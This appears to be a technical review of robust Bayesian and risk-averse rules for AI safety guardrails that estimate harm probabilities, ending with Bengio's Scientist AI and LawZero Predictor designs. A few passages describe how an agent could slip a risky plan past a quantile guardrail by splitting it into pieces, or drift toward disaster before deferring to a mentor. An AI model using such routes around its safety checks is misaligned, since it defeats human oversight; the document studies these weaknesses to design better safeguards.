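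Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits I. J. Good with the idea that vague prior information can only be expressed by a class of priors, and a 1984 essay by Berger with reviving it. In one of Sivaganesan's examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test with a standard error of 10 points. The prior for the child's true score is a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If up to 10% of this prior may be wrong, within limits on its shape, the posterior probability that the true score is above 100 lies between 0.89 and 0.91, so the choice among these priors has little effect on it.

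The range widens when the data conflict with the prior. Another of Sivaganesan's examples has a measurement with a standard error of 1 and a prior centered on zero with a variance of 2. If the measurement is 1, the interval that has 95% posterior probability under the original prior has between 94.5% and 95.1% across the class of priors. If the measurement is 3, the range is 86.1% to 96.3%. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, find the same connection more generally. The inferences they study are robust when the true value lies where the prior is concentrated, but may not be when it lies in the prior's tails. A dangerous true hypothesis to which the designer gave little prior weight would be an example of the latter.

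### Contaminating the prior

The class that statisticians have studied most closely in this setting has a simple form. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write each prior in it as

π = (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

where π₀ is the prior that the analyst started with, q is a "contamination", and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible. With ε = 0.1, nine tenths of the prior stays fixed and the last tenth can go anywhere. Huber worked out the range of posterior probabilities for arbitrary contaminations in 1973.

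The worked example with five hypotheses shows how this compares with the cautious rule. Finding the worst contamination takes only five calculations. According to *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013), every prior in the class is a mixture of the priors that put all the contamination on a single hypothesis, and the highest posterior average must occur at one of these. If all of ε goes to hypothesis j, the average becomes

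[(1 − ε) × A + ε × r(j) × h(j)] / [(1 − ε) + ε × r(j)]

Here A is the original average, 0.03475, and r(j) is the original posterior weight of hypothesis j divided by its prior weight. For hypothesis 4, r is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, so with ε = 0.1 the average is

(0.9 × 0.03475 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.60) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.047

No other choice of j gives more. Contaminating hypothesis 1 instead gives the lower end of the range.

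| ε | Lowest average harm | Highest average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

With a rejection threshold of C = 0.05, a guardrail that used the upper end would allow the action at ε = 0.1 and refuse it at ε = 0.2, switching at about 0.12. The upper end reaches the cautious rule's 0.60 only when ε is about 0.97, which means having almost no confidence in the original prior.

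The bound rises so slowly because updating on the data also reweights the contamination. Al-Labadi and Evans show that the new posterior is a mixture of the original posterior and the posterior from q alone, with q's share adjusted for how well q predicted the data. Hypothesis 4 gave the data a fifth of the probability that the original prior did, so its extra 10% of prior weight shrinks to about 2% of the posterior.

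### Varying the prior or varying the hypothesis

Robust Bayesians vary the prior, whereas the cautious rule keeps one prior and varies the hypothesis. With Γ for the class of priors and w_π(i) for the posterior weight of hypothesis i under prior π, the two estimates are

robust bound = max over π in Γ of Σᵢ [ w_π(i) × h(i) ]

cautious estimate = max over i in the plausible set of h(i)

Under each prior in Γ, the robust Bayesian still averages over all the hypotheses, so those that predict little harm lower the estimated harm probability. The cautious rule uses its single prior to decide which hypotheses are plausible, then takes the highest harm probability among them instead of averaging.

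The two numbers therefore protect against different errors. If a careful person would, after reflection, settle on one of the priors in Γ, the robust bound is at least as high as that person's harm probability. But if hypothesis 4 is true, the action causes harm 60% of the time, and the bound of 0.047 is about 13 times too low.

The cautious estimate can be described as a kind of robust bound, since it is the highest average under any posterior that puts all its weight on the plausible set. But no class of priors chosen in advance would behave the same way. The cautious rule drops hypothesis 4 once its weight is too small, whereas if Γ contains a prior that puts all its weight on hypothesis 4, Bayes' rule leaves that weight unchanged unless the data rule the hypothesis out completely.

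That difference can also make the robust bound stricter than the cautious rule. Suppose a hypothesis fits the data as well as its rivals, predicts certain harm from one untried action, and has a prior weight of one in a million. If the rivals all predict no harm, the posterior average probability of harm is one in a million, and the cautious rule with α = 0.03 excludes the hypothesis and gives zero. With ε = 0.1, the contaminated prior can move a tenth of its weight onto this hypothesis, so the bound is just over 0.10 and the guardrail blocks the action. A copy of the true hypothesis with one invented disaster added would have the same effect. The amount of weight that can be moved doesn't depend on the hypothesis's original prior, so a penalty for longer descriptions doesn't reduce it.

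Statisticians have their own reasons to exclude strange contaminations. Berger and Berliner consider versions in which q must be symmetric with a single peak, or in which the whole prior must keep a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989) work out the posterior ranges for single-peaked contaminations in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*. Requiring a single peak makes sense for a quantity such as a test score, but it is hard to apply to a list of hypotheses about the world, which has no natural order and so no peak.

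Another class, the *density-ratio class*, limits errors by proportion. Each hypothesis has a lower and an upper limit on its prior weight, and the analyst then rescales the weights to sum to one. The highest average harm is 0.12 if each of the five prior weights may be anything from half to twice its original value, and 0.56 if each may be off by a factor of ten either way. For the hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, the same factor of ten raises the bound to only about one in 10,000. This class seems a better match for priors based on description length, in which a change of language shifts every weight by some factor. But Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, warns that the limits can be very hard to assess.

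Berger and Berliner gave more attention to a different use of the class, in which they select the single prior that makes the observed data most probable. In the worked example, this puts the contamination on hypothesis 1, which fits best, and with ε = 0.1 the average harm falls to 0.027. A forecaster might want that, but it would make a guardrail less cautious than plain averaging, because the most dangerous hypotheses here are also the ones that fit worst.

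### Decisions and betting prices

Given a class of priors Γ, the *Γ-minimax* rule chooses the option whose highest expected loss under any prior in Γ is smallest. If Γ contains a single prior, this is ordinary Bayesian decision-making, and if Γ contains every prior, it amounts to preparing for the worst hypothesis. A guardrail using this rule would compare the upper bound on harm, instead of the average, with the expected-cost threshold c/L. With more than one prior, the best plan made before the data arrive can differ from the best choice made afterwards, because the prior that is worst for the plan as a whole need not be the worst one given the observed data. A guardrail checks each action after seeing the data, so it would use the later choice.

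Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* starts from betting prices instead. The *lower probability* of harm is the highest price at which someone would buy a ticket that pays $1 if harm occurs, and the *upper probability* is the lowest price at which they would sell it. With the range for ε = 0.1, that person buys at up to 2.7 cents, sells at 4.7 cents or more, and does neither in between. Pericchi cites Walley for a proof that someone can bet this way coherently without settling on one probability. In robust Bayesian analysis, each prior in the class should be believable by itself, while in Walley's approach, as Pericchi explains, only the class as a whole has to be reasonable.

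Walley's approach also allows someone to start from near ignorance. Pericchi notes that if the class includes every possible prior, to represent complete ignorance, the posterior bounds are usually 0 and 1. The bottom row of the table comes close to this, with a range from 0.001 to 0.95, and the cautious rule gives the upper end as its estimate when α is close to zero. Pericchi's compromise is to leave the most important feature of the prior open and fix something else. For example, a class for estimating a location might contain priors with the same shape and width, centered anywhere on the line. Every prior in this class responds to the data, so the posterior range is informative even though the prior range was not.

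### When more data widen the range

New data can widen the range of answers instead of narrowing it, an effect that Seidenfeld and Wasserman analyzed in 1993 under the name *dilation*. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) describes it as a posterior range that is larger than the prior range. In extreme cases, the range widens whatever the data turn out to be.

Suppose a worker tossed a fair coin to decide whether to leave a valve open. Raising the pressure causes harm with probability 0.08 if the valve is open and never if it is closed, so the probability of harm is exactly 0.04. A sensor shows the valve's position, but it may be wired backwards, and the probability of that could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Whether the sensor reads "open" or "closed", the probability that the valve is open then lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the probability of harm lies between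 0.008 and 0.072. A guardrail that compares the upper end of the range with C = 0.05 would allow the action before anyone looked at the sensor and refuse it afterwards.

The cautious rule has the same problem. Suppose the two hypotheses are that the wiring is correct and that it is reversed, with equal weights. Before the reading, both give a harm probability of 0.04. Both also make "open" and "closed" readings equally likely, so the reading leaves the weights unchanged. But after the reading, one hypothesis implies that the valve is certainly open, so the cautious estimate rises to 0.08, while the average stays at 0.04. The cautious rule's guarantee still holds because the estimate errs on the high side. However, an agent that benefits from acting would sometimes do better if the guardrail had less information, which is an undesirable incentive in a safety system.

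Very large classes of priors can give worse bounds. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) examines the best possible upper and lower bounds on the posterior probability that a system is unsafe, given a set of priors. These bounds can fail, for example, when a stress lies between 0 and 1 and the class of priors fixes only its expected average, at 0.1. Before any data, the probability that the stress reaches 0.5 is at most 0.2, by Markov's inequality. After sufficiently precise data, the upper bound is 1, because the class still includes priors under which hardly any distribution except a dangerous one could have produced exactly these data. Such priors also made the data extremely improbable in advance, so a natural remedy is to discard priors that predicted the data badly.

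### Discarding first and then taking the worst case

The philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed a rule of this general form in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). They describe a woman who can bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match very well and considers them evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better, but not which one. If she had to give a single probability that a particular player wins, she might say 50% for each match, but it would be odd to treat the three bets alike.

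Gärdenfors and Sahlin represent a decision-maker's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, each with a degree of reliability. She drops the distributions below a reliability threshold, which depends on how much risk she will accept, and chooses the bet with the highest minimum expected utility under the rest. If a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 when the chosen player wins, she may buy it for the match she knows well, because the chance of winning is near 50% under all the reliable distributions. For the match she knows nothing about, a chance of zero is as reliable as any other, so she declines. The cautious rule has the same two steps. Gärdenfors and Sahlin leave open where the reliability comes from. The decision-maker has to judge it separately rather than calculate it from the data, so their rule has no counterpart to the failure probability δ.

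The economists Epstein and Schneider filled that gap in 2007 in *Learning under Ambiguity*, with a rule that uses the data to determine which theories to discard. The decision-maker starts with many theories, each consisting of a prior and an account of how the data arise. They keep a theory if the probability it assigned to all the data so far is at least a fraction α of the probability the best theory assigned. They then update each remaining theory by Bayes' rule and choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility across those theories. Because the test uses all the data each time, a discarded theory can return if later data favor it.

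If each hypothesis in the worked example counts as a theory, the likelihoods relative to the best are 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. A cut-off of 0.03 keeps the first four, and the highest harm probability among them is 0.60, the same as under the cautious rule. This agreement depends on the equal priors, because the likelihood test does not use a hypothesis's prior plausibility. Like the cut by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the test is unaffected by splitting hypotheses but cannot screen out elaborate ones with invented disasters.

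Ville's inequality gives this cut a guarantee as well, though Epstein and Schneider did not set out to prove it. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the probability is at most α that the data ever become more than 1/α times as likely under a given rival as under the truth. With four rivals and α = 0.03, the chance that the test ever drops the true hypothesis is at most 4 × 0.03, or 12%. The cautious rule's bound for this example is 15%. But the likelihood test's bound adds α for every rival, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite list. The cautious rule can handle an infinite list because its prior gives most entries very little weight.

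*Occam's window*, which Madigan and Raftery introduced in 1994 for averaging over statistical models, discards implausible models but averages over the rest instead of taking the worst case. It drops every model whose posterior probability is too far below that of the best one, commonly by more than a factor of 20. A stricter form also drops a complicated model if a simpler one nested inside it has more support. The analyst rescales the remaining weights before averaging. In the worked example, a factor of 20 puts the cut at a weight of 0.025, so the window contains hypotheses 1 to 4, as the plausible set does with α = 0.03. The average over these four is 0.026, while the worst case is 0.60.

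The window makes averaging less cautious here, since the full average was 0.035. With a factor of 10, hypothesis 4 drops out as well and the average falls to about 0.001. Madigan and Raftery wanted to keep the calculation manageable and avoid models that the data had discredited, and leaving out a model with a weight of 1% makes little difference to ordinary predictions. For rare harms, the discarded models may account for nearly all of the estimated risk, so discarding them can make an average unsafe even though it makes a worst-case rule usable.

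### Agents that plan for the worst

Cohen and Hutter recount that Heger designed a reinforcement learner in 1994 that maximizes its worst-case return, and that Gaskett found in 2003 that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good in practice. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui took the worst case only over probabilities of moving between states that were within some tolerance of the estimated values. This assumes that the agent knows those probabilities fairly well in every state, but to learn them it would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

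Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids that assumption by relying on a mentor, who can be a human or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps the highest-ranked ones, stopping once their combined weight exceeds β. It then scores each plan by its expected future reward under the kept hypothesis that is worst for that plan, and follows the plan with the highest score. In the worked example, β = 0.9 would keep hypotheses 1 to 3, and β = 0.97 would also keep hypothesis 4. The design adapts an earlier agent by Sunehag and Hutter that assumed the best case, which encourages exploration. Assuming the worst case discourages exploration, so without a mentor the agent might never learn that anything new is safe.

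At each step, the agent decides whether to let the mentor act. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behavior, each in proportion to its posterior weight, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. Both results are asymptotic, so they don't bound how long either takes.

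Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. The designer does not have to describe the event, or even think of it. The proof uses a copy of the true hypothesis, changed so that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until the event happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the hypotheses the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor.

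These same invented disasters lead the cautious rule to block harmless actions when α is tiny. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, they keep the agent from causing an unprecedented catastrophe. But the theorem doesn't distinguish catastrophes from successes, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid unprecedented catastrophes will also leave unprecedented successes to its mentor.

The theorem puts the probability of success at no less than

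1 − (1 − β) / (c × prior weight of the true hypothesis)

Suppose that prior weight is 1% and describing the exception takes 40 bits, which makes c about 10⁻¹². A 99% guarantee then requires β to be within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1, so the agent has to consider almost everything it can conceive of. Starting with a period of learning from the mentor, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, would help by a factor of at most 100, because observing the mentor doesn't change c unless the event occurs.

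The theorem also exempts the mentor's actions. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor had made every choice, the observer would probably never have reached that conclusion. The theorem allows this shift in belief if the mentor makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. By the same reasoning, an agent could bring a situation close to disaster one harmless step at a time and then hand over to a mentor who does not see the danger, so the guarantee depends on the mentor's judgment in situations the mentor would not have created.

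### Imitating only when the models agree

The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues is designed to act as a human demonstrator would, not to pursue a reward. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator. It narrows them in the same way as the cautious rule, then assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.

Suppose two models remain, one giving action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, and the other giving each action 0.5. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to choose. The more the models' probabilities differ, the more often it asks. If the true model is among those it considers, the imitator's probability of taking any given action on its own is never higher than the demonstrator's probability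 of taking that action.

As under the cautious rule, the true model very probably stays in the set if α is small enough. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if it does, the imitator's behavior converges to the demonstrator's, requests for help become rare, and any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The last result doesn't require a definition of harm, because it covers any catastrophe that the demonstrator would almost never cause.

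In their toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. A client leaves after finding strong evidence that the choices no longer follow the right pattern, and some leave the first time a restaurant lacks a feature they always insist on. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average and never lost a client. A client needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

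The proven bounds are much weaker than the toy example's results. The theorem on requests for help bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. With the example's settings and equal prior weights, that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the observed frequency suggests that the actual sum is at most a few hundred. The bound on unlikely events is even weaker. For a run of this length, it is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is smaller than one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. The example is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorems are, but it is very small and its list of models contains the true one.

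An imitator gets its safety from the demonstrator, so it doesn't need to estimate harm, but it can't judge an action that the demonstrator would never consider. A guardrail has to judge such actions, so it needs harm probabilities. Bengio and colleagues adopted the cut and the guarantee for their cautious rule but left out the demonstrator. An imitator loses only the time it takes to ask a question when its models disagree, but a guardrail blocks the action when its hypotheses disagree. In the bandit simulation, the episode ended once the guardrail had refused all ten arms.

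## Rules between the average and the absolute worst case

A guardrail can also average over only the most pessimistic part of the posterior. Investors use a measure of this kind, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), to judge how bad a portfolio's worst outcomes are. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it as the expected loss among the worst outcomes, commonly the worst 10%, 5% or 1%.

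A guardrail can use this measure with hypotheses in place of outcomes and harm probabilities in place of losses. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least alarming, takes them in order until it reaches a share β of the posterior weight, and averages the harm probabilities over that share. At β = 1 this *tail average* is the plain average, and as β approaches zero it becomes the harm probability under the most alarming hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's β was also a share of the posterior weight, but they counted it from the most credible hypothesis down.

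The share may end partway through a hypothesis, in which case only part of its weight counts. In the worked example with β = 0.03, the share takes in the whole 1% of hypothesis 5 and two of the four percentage points of hypothesis 4:

(0.01 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60) / 0.03 ≈ 0.72

The 1999 definition assumes a distribution without jumps, but a distribution over a list of hypotheses has them. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition to distributions made up of separate scenarios.

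### How the estimates line up

A simpler measure, *value at risk*, uses only the cut-off. For a guardrail, this cut-off, or *quantile*, is the highest value p for which the hypotheses that predict a harm probability of at least p have a combined weight of at least β. With β = 0.03 it is 0.60, because hypotheses 4 and 5 both predict at least 0.60 and together hold 5% of the weight.

For any α, the estimates come in a fixed order:

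highest h with w ≥ α ≤ quantile at α ≤ tail average at α ≤ average / α

This is a derivation rather than a published theorem. If a hypothesis has a weight of at least α, the group of hypotheses that predict at least as much harm includes it and so also weighs at least α. The quantile therefore can't be lower than that hypothesis's harm probability. The tail average can't be lower than the quantile, because every harm probability in it is at least as high. The tail average is a sum divided by α, and that sum is part of the full average, so the tail average can't exceed the full average divided by α.

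| α or β | Highest h with w ≥ α | Quantile | Tail average | Average / α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None qualifies | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.5 |

Whenever the true hypothesis has a weight of at least α, all four estimates are at least as high as the true probability of harm, so the quantile and the tail average have the same guarantee as the cautious rule. The ordering holds for the simple cut at a weight of α, but with the running total, the cautious estimate can be higher than the tail average. In the earlier case of a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, where one predicts certain harm and is in the plausible set, the cautious estimate is 1 and the tail average at 0.03 is 0.033.

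Splitting hypothesis 4 into four equal variants lowered the cautious estimate from 0.60 to 0.002, but it changes neither the quantile nor the tail average, because both add up the variants' weights. This holds only if the variants predict the same probability of harm. If hypothesis 4 instead splits into one variant that predicts certain harm and another that predicts a 20% chance, the tail average at 0.03 rises from 0.72 to 0.98. Splitting until every hypothesis predicts either certain harm or none gives the last column of the table, capped at 1.

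### Quantile or tail average

A designer who cares only about the guarantee should prefer the quantile, because it gives the same guarantee with a lower estimate and so would block fewer actions.

The tail average has the advantage of counting what lies beyond the cut-off, which the quantile ignores. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes this point about value at risk in general, which limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are. Suppose an action causes harm with probability 0.95 under hypothesis 5 and is harmless under the others. At β = 0.03 the quantile is zero, but the tail average is 0.32, so a guardrail with C = 0.05 would refuse the action. The tail average also causes more false alarms. With these settings, a hypothesis that predicts harm with certainty can block an action by itself if its weight is just over 0.15%, compared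 with the 3% it needs under the quantile.

The quantile jumps, as the cautious estimate does. If new data lower the combined weight of hypotheses 4 and 5 from 3.1% to 2.9%, the quantile at 0.03 drops from 0.60 to 0.002. The tail average falls only from 0.67 to 0.65 if the two hypotheses keep their relative weights.

A third difference appears when an agent takes several actions. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that the value at risk of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate values. The same thing can happen with harm. Say one action is certain to cause harm under a hypothesis with a weight of 2%, and another is certain to cause harm under a different hypothesis with the same weight. At β = 0.03, the quantile is 0 for each action but 1 for the two together. An agent could therefore get a risky plan past a quantile rule by submitting it in pieces. The tail average is 0.67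 for each action and 1 for both, so a tail-average rule with a threshold below 0.67 would reject each piece.

The tail average is fairly easy to compute, too. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that it equals the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + (1/β) × Σᵢ w(i) × max(h(i) − t, 0)

The best t is the quantile. In the worked example this gives 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.35 / 0.03, which is again 0.72. A system that can sample hypotheses from its posterior can replace the weighted sum with a mean over the samples, without searching a plausible set. But this estimate is too low on average, because the minimization fits t to the sample. A very small β also requires many samples, because most draws miss the tail.

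### The exponential average

The economists Hansen and Sargent reached another compromise by asking how a policymaker should act when no model is fully trustworthy. Their examples include a central bank with two rival accounts of inflation and unemployment. *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* (2005) has the decision-maker imagine an opponent who shifts the weights on the submodels to make the outcome worse, but who incurs a penalty that depends on relative entropy, Σ p × log(p/w), where w is the original weight on a submodel and p is the shifted one. Hansen and Sargent choose this measure because a model close to the original in relative entropy is hard to distinguish from it statistically.

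For a guardrail, the opponent tries to raise the probability of harm. If k is the strength of the caution, the result is

max over p of { Σᵢ p(i) × h(i) − (1/k) × Σᵢ p(i) × log[p(i)/w(i)] } = (1/k) × log Σᵢ w(i) × exp[k × h(i)]

The right-hand side is called the *exponential* or *entropic average*. It approaches the plain average as k approaches zero and the highest harm probability as k grows. In the worked example it is 0.049 at k = 1, 0.50 at k = 10 and 0.90 at k = 100, and it passes C = 0.05 at about k = 1.07.

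At k = 10 the opponent moves about 89% of the weight to hypothesis 5 and 11% to hypothesis 4. Under these weights the average harm is 0.91, and subtracting a penalty of 0.40 gives 0.50. The penalty makes the exponential average lower than the worst average within a given distance of the posterior. The two are still closely related because, as *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains, the penalty can serve as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a limit on the distance, measured here by relative entropy. At k = 1 the limit is 0.017 and the worst average is 0.066. At k = 10 the limit is about 4.0 and the worst average is 0.91.

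The exponential average is less suitable for the guarantee about the true hypothesis. An opponent who moves all the weight to that hypothesis pays log(1/w*)/k, so if its weight w* is at least α,

h* ≤ exponential average + log(1/α)/k

With α = 0.03 and k = 10, the second term is 0.35 and the bound is 0.85, compared with 0.72 for the tail average. If C is 0.05 and k is 70 or less, the second term alone exceeds the limit, so the guardrail would refuse every action. When k is above 70, the exponential average in the worked example is already close to the absolute worst case.

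A designer may doubt the hypotheses themselves as well as the weights on them. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) studies a rule with two layers, each with a penalty for one kind of doubt, and proves that the layers collapse into one exactly when the penalties are equal. The result then depends only on the *predictive distribution*, the weighted average of all the models' predictions. For a yes-or-no harm, that distribution is given by the average harm probability. A guardrail with equal penalties would therefore look robust but rank actions exactly as posterior averaging does.

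Hashidate finds that, with unequal penalties, the caution applied to an action depends approximately on the share of the variance in its outcome that comes from disagreement among the models. That share is zero for an action with a risk of 0.024 under every hypothesis, and about 59% for an action with the same average risk but a risk of 0.60 under hypothesis 4 and zero under the others. The guardrail applies more caution to the second action only if it is set to allow for more error in its weights than in the individual hypotheses.

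### Agents that plan with uncertain models

Researchers have applied such rules to agents that plan many steps ahead without knowing how their actions change the world. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states of the world, the probability of moving between them after each action, and the rewards. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) propose *percentile criteria*. One form selects the strategy with the highest return that can be achieved with, say, 95% confidence, which is a quantile over hypotheses. They find that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A guardrail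 that evaluates one proposed action under a short list of hypotheses avoids this difficulty because it only has to sort the list.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) investigates a counterpart of the tail average called "Bayesian epistemic CVaR". It computes the expected return under each model, then averages these returns over the fraction of models where they are lowest.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, instead average over the worst share β of outcomes. This accounts for both a bad model and bad luck under a good one. They show that it is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can make any sequence of events up to 1/β times as likely. At β = 0.03, the adversary could make a bad model eleven times as likely and a run of bad luck within it three times as likely.

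In one test, an agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in each of six rounds. It does not know its chance of winning, though its prior puts most of the probability on good odds. In the other test, a car chooses between kinds of road with unknown travel times, and earns more for arriving sooner. The table shows the average results over 2,000 episodes.

| What the agent maximizes | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: all | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: all |
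|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all outcomes | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Mean of the worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

The most cautious betting agent kept almost exactly the money it started with, so it gave up nearly all the possible gains. In the driving test, β adjusted the level of caution more gradually. Planning for the worst 20% reduced the average reward by about a quarter but more than tripled the result in the worst 3% of episodes.

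Rigter and colleagues also tried a method that averages the models first and then plans for the worst 3% of outcomes. In the betting game, it lost everything in the worst 3% of episodes because the averaged model underestimates the chance of a long losing streak. The prior puts the average chance of losing a round at 1 in 11, so under the averaged model the chance of six straight losses is about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the prior itself, it is about 1.9%, since a player who keeps losing is probably in a game with bad odds. A guardrail would make the same mistake if it averaged the risk of one step and then treated the steps as independent.

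These tests draw the true model from the agent's own prior, as the exploding bandit does, so they don't show how well the method works with a bad prior. The method also doesn't carry over directly to a yes-or-no harm. The worst share β of outcomes then includes as many of the harmful outcomes as fit, so the probability of harm within it is the average probability divided by β, capped at 1. This depends only on the average, so disagreement among the hypotheses has no effect, as with equal penalties in Hashidate's rule. To account for disagreement, a guardrail has to use the worst share of hypotheses instead of outcomes.

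*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) does this for safety limits in general. It measures how far a decision would violate a limit under each possible setting of the unknown parameters, and requires the average over the worst share of the posterior to be at most zero. If the violation is the harm probability minus C, this rules out any action whose tail average of the harm probability exceeds C. The paper uses the requirement to choose experiments whose data will narrow down the parameters that matter to the decision.

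*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) starts from a *credal set*, a collection of probability distributions that are all still plausible. It selects one by a cautious rule and minimizes CVaR under that distribution. Earlier methods usually trained an ensemble to form such a set, but this one needs only one pass through one network, which would matter for a check that runs before every action. In a medical example, the method had a lower CVaR and avoided catastrophic decisions.

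The four guardrails that Bengio and colleagues tested on the exploding bandit did not include a quantile or a tail average, but a tail average's decisions before the first pull are easy to calculate. With C = 0.1 and β = 0.5, it allows arms with up to three features and refuses all ten arms in about 15% of episodes, compared with fewer than 1% for averaging and 57% for the cautious rule with a very small α. At β = 0.1, it refuses as often as that cautious rule, even though a 90% guarantee needs a far smaller β, about 0.0001.

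## The two rules in the Scientist AI guardrail, 2024 to 2026

Bengio and his collaborators described four versions of their guardrail between February 2024 and July 2026. The earlier versions use the worst plausible case, and the latest uses the posterior average.

### From a search for danger to an average

In February 2024, Bengio wanted the guardrail to search for any plausible hypothesis that predicts major harm. The August 2024 paper turned this search into the cautious rule and gave it a guarantee.

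In a summary of that paper, Bengio listed what a working guardrail would still need. Its estimate must not greatly exceed the true risk. The guardrail must also find an alarming but plausible hypothesis quickly, while the action waits for approval. Because a complete account of the world is too large to compute with, it may have to use partial explanations, much as people do when they think cautiously about what could go wrong.

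The February 2025 paper on superintelligent agents made the guardrail part of a larger proposal called *Scientist AI*, a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses and put bounds on the worst outcomes of granting a request. For the long term, they planned to train a new network from scratch to estimate the posterior average. They wanted to start from scratch because a model that had learned to imitate people might have picked up human goals.

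The 2025 guardrail combines the two rules. It blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety rules. In the step-by-step version, the system generates the plausible readings and then estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them.

Taken literally, that last step can be stricter than the cautious rule. Suppose a safety rule has three plausible readings, and an output has a 2% chance of violating each, but under different circumstances. The average and the highest probability are both 2%, but the chance of violating at least one reading is 6%. This figure can never be lower than the highest probability, and it can keep growing as the system adds readings, however little weight they have. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues describe averaging over the readings instead.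 They deliberately avoid equations, so it is unclear which calculation they intend.

### The 2026 guardrail

LawZero, a nonprofit research organization that Bengio founded, published the latest design in June 2026 and revised it in July. The design's core is the *Predictor*, a neural network that Bengio and colleagues propose to train toward the Bayesian posterior. Given a statement and some context, the Predictor estimates the probability that the statement is true. The hypotheses behind the posterior are causal models, and the design assumes that at least one of them is correct.

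The training data keep claims separate from facts. If a website calls a pill harmless, the data record only that the site made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor assigns a probability to whether the pill really is harmless. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, which is meant to leave it no incentive to report a low risk just to get an action approved.

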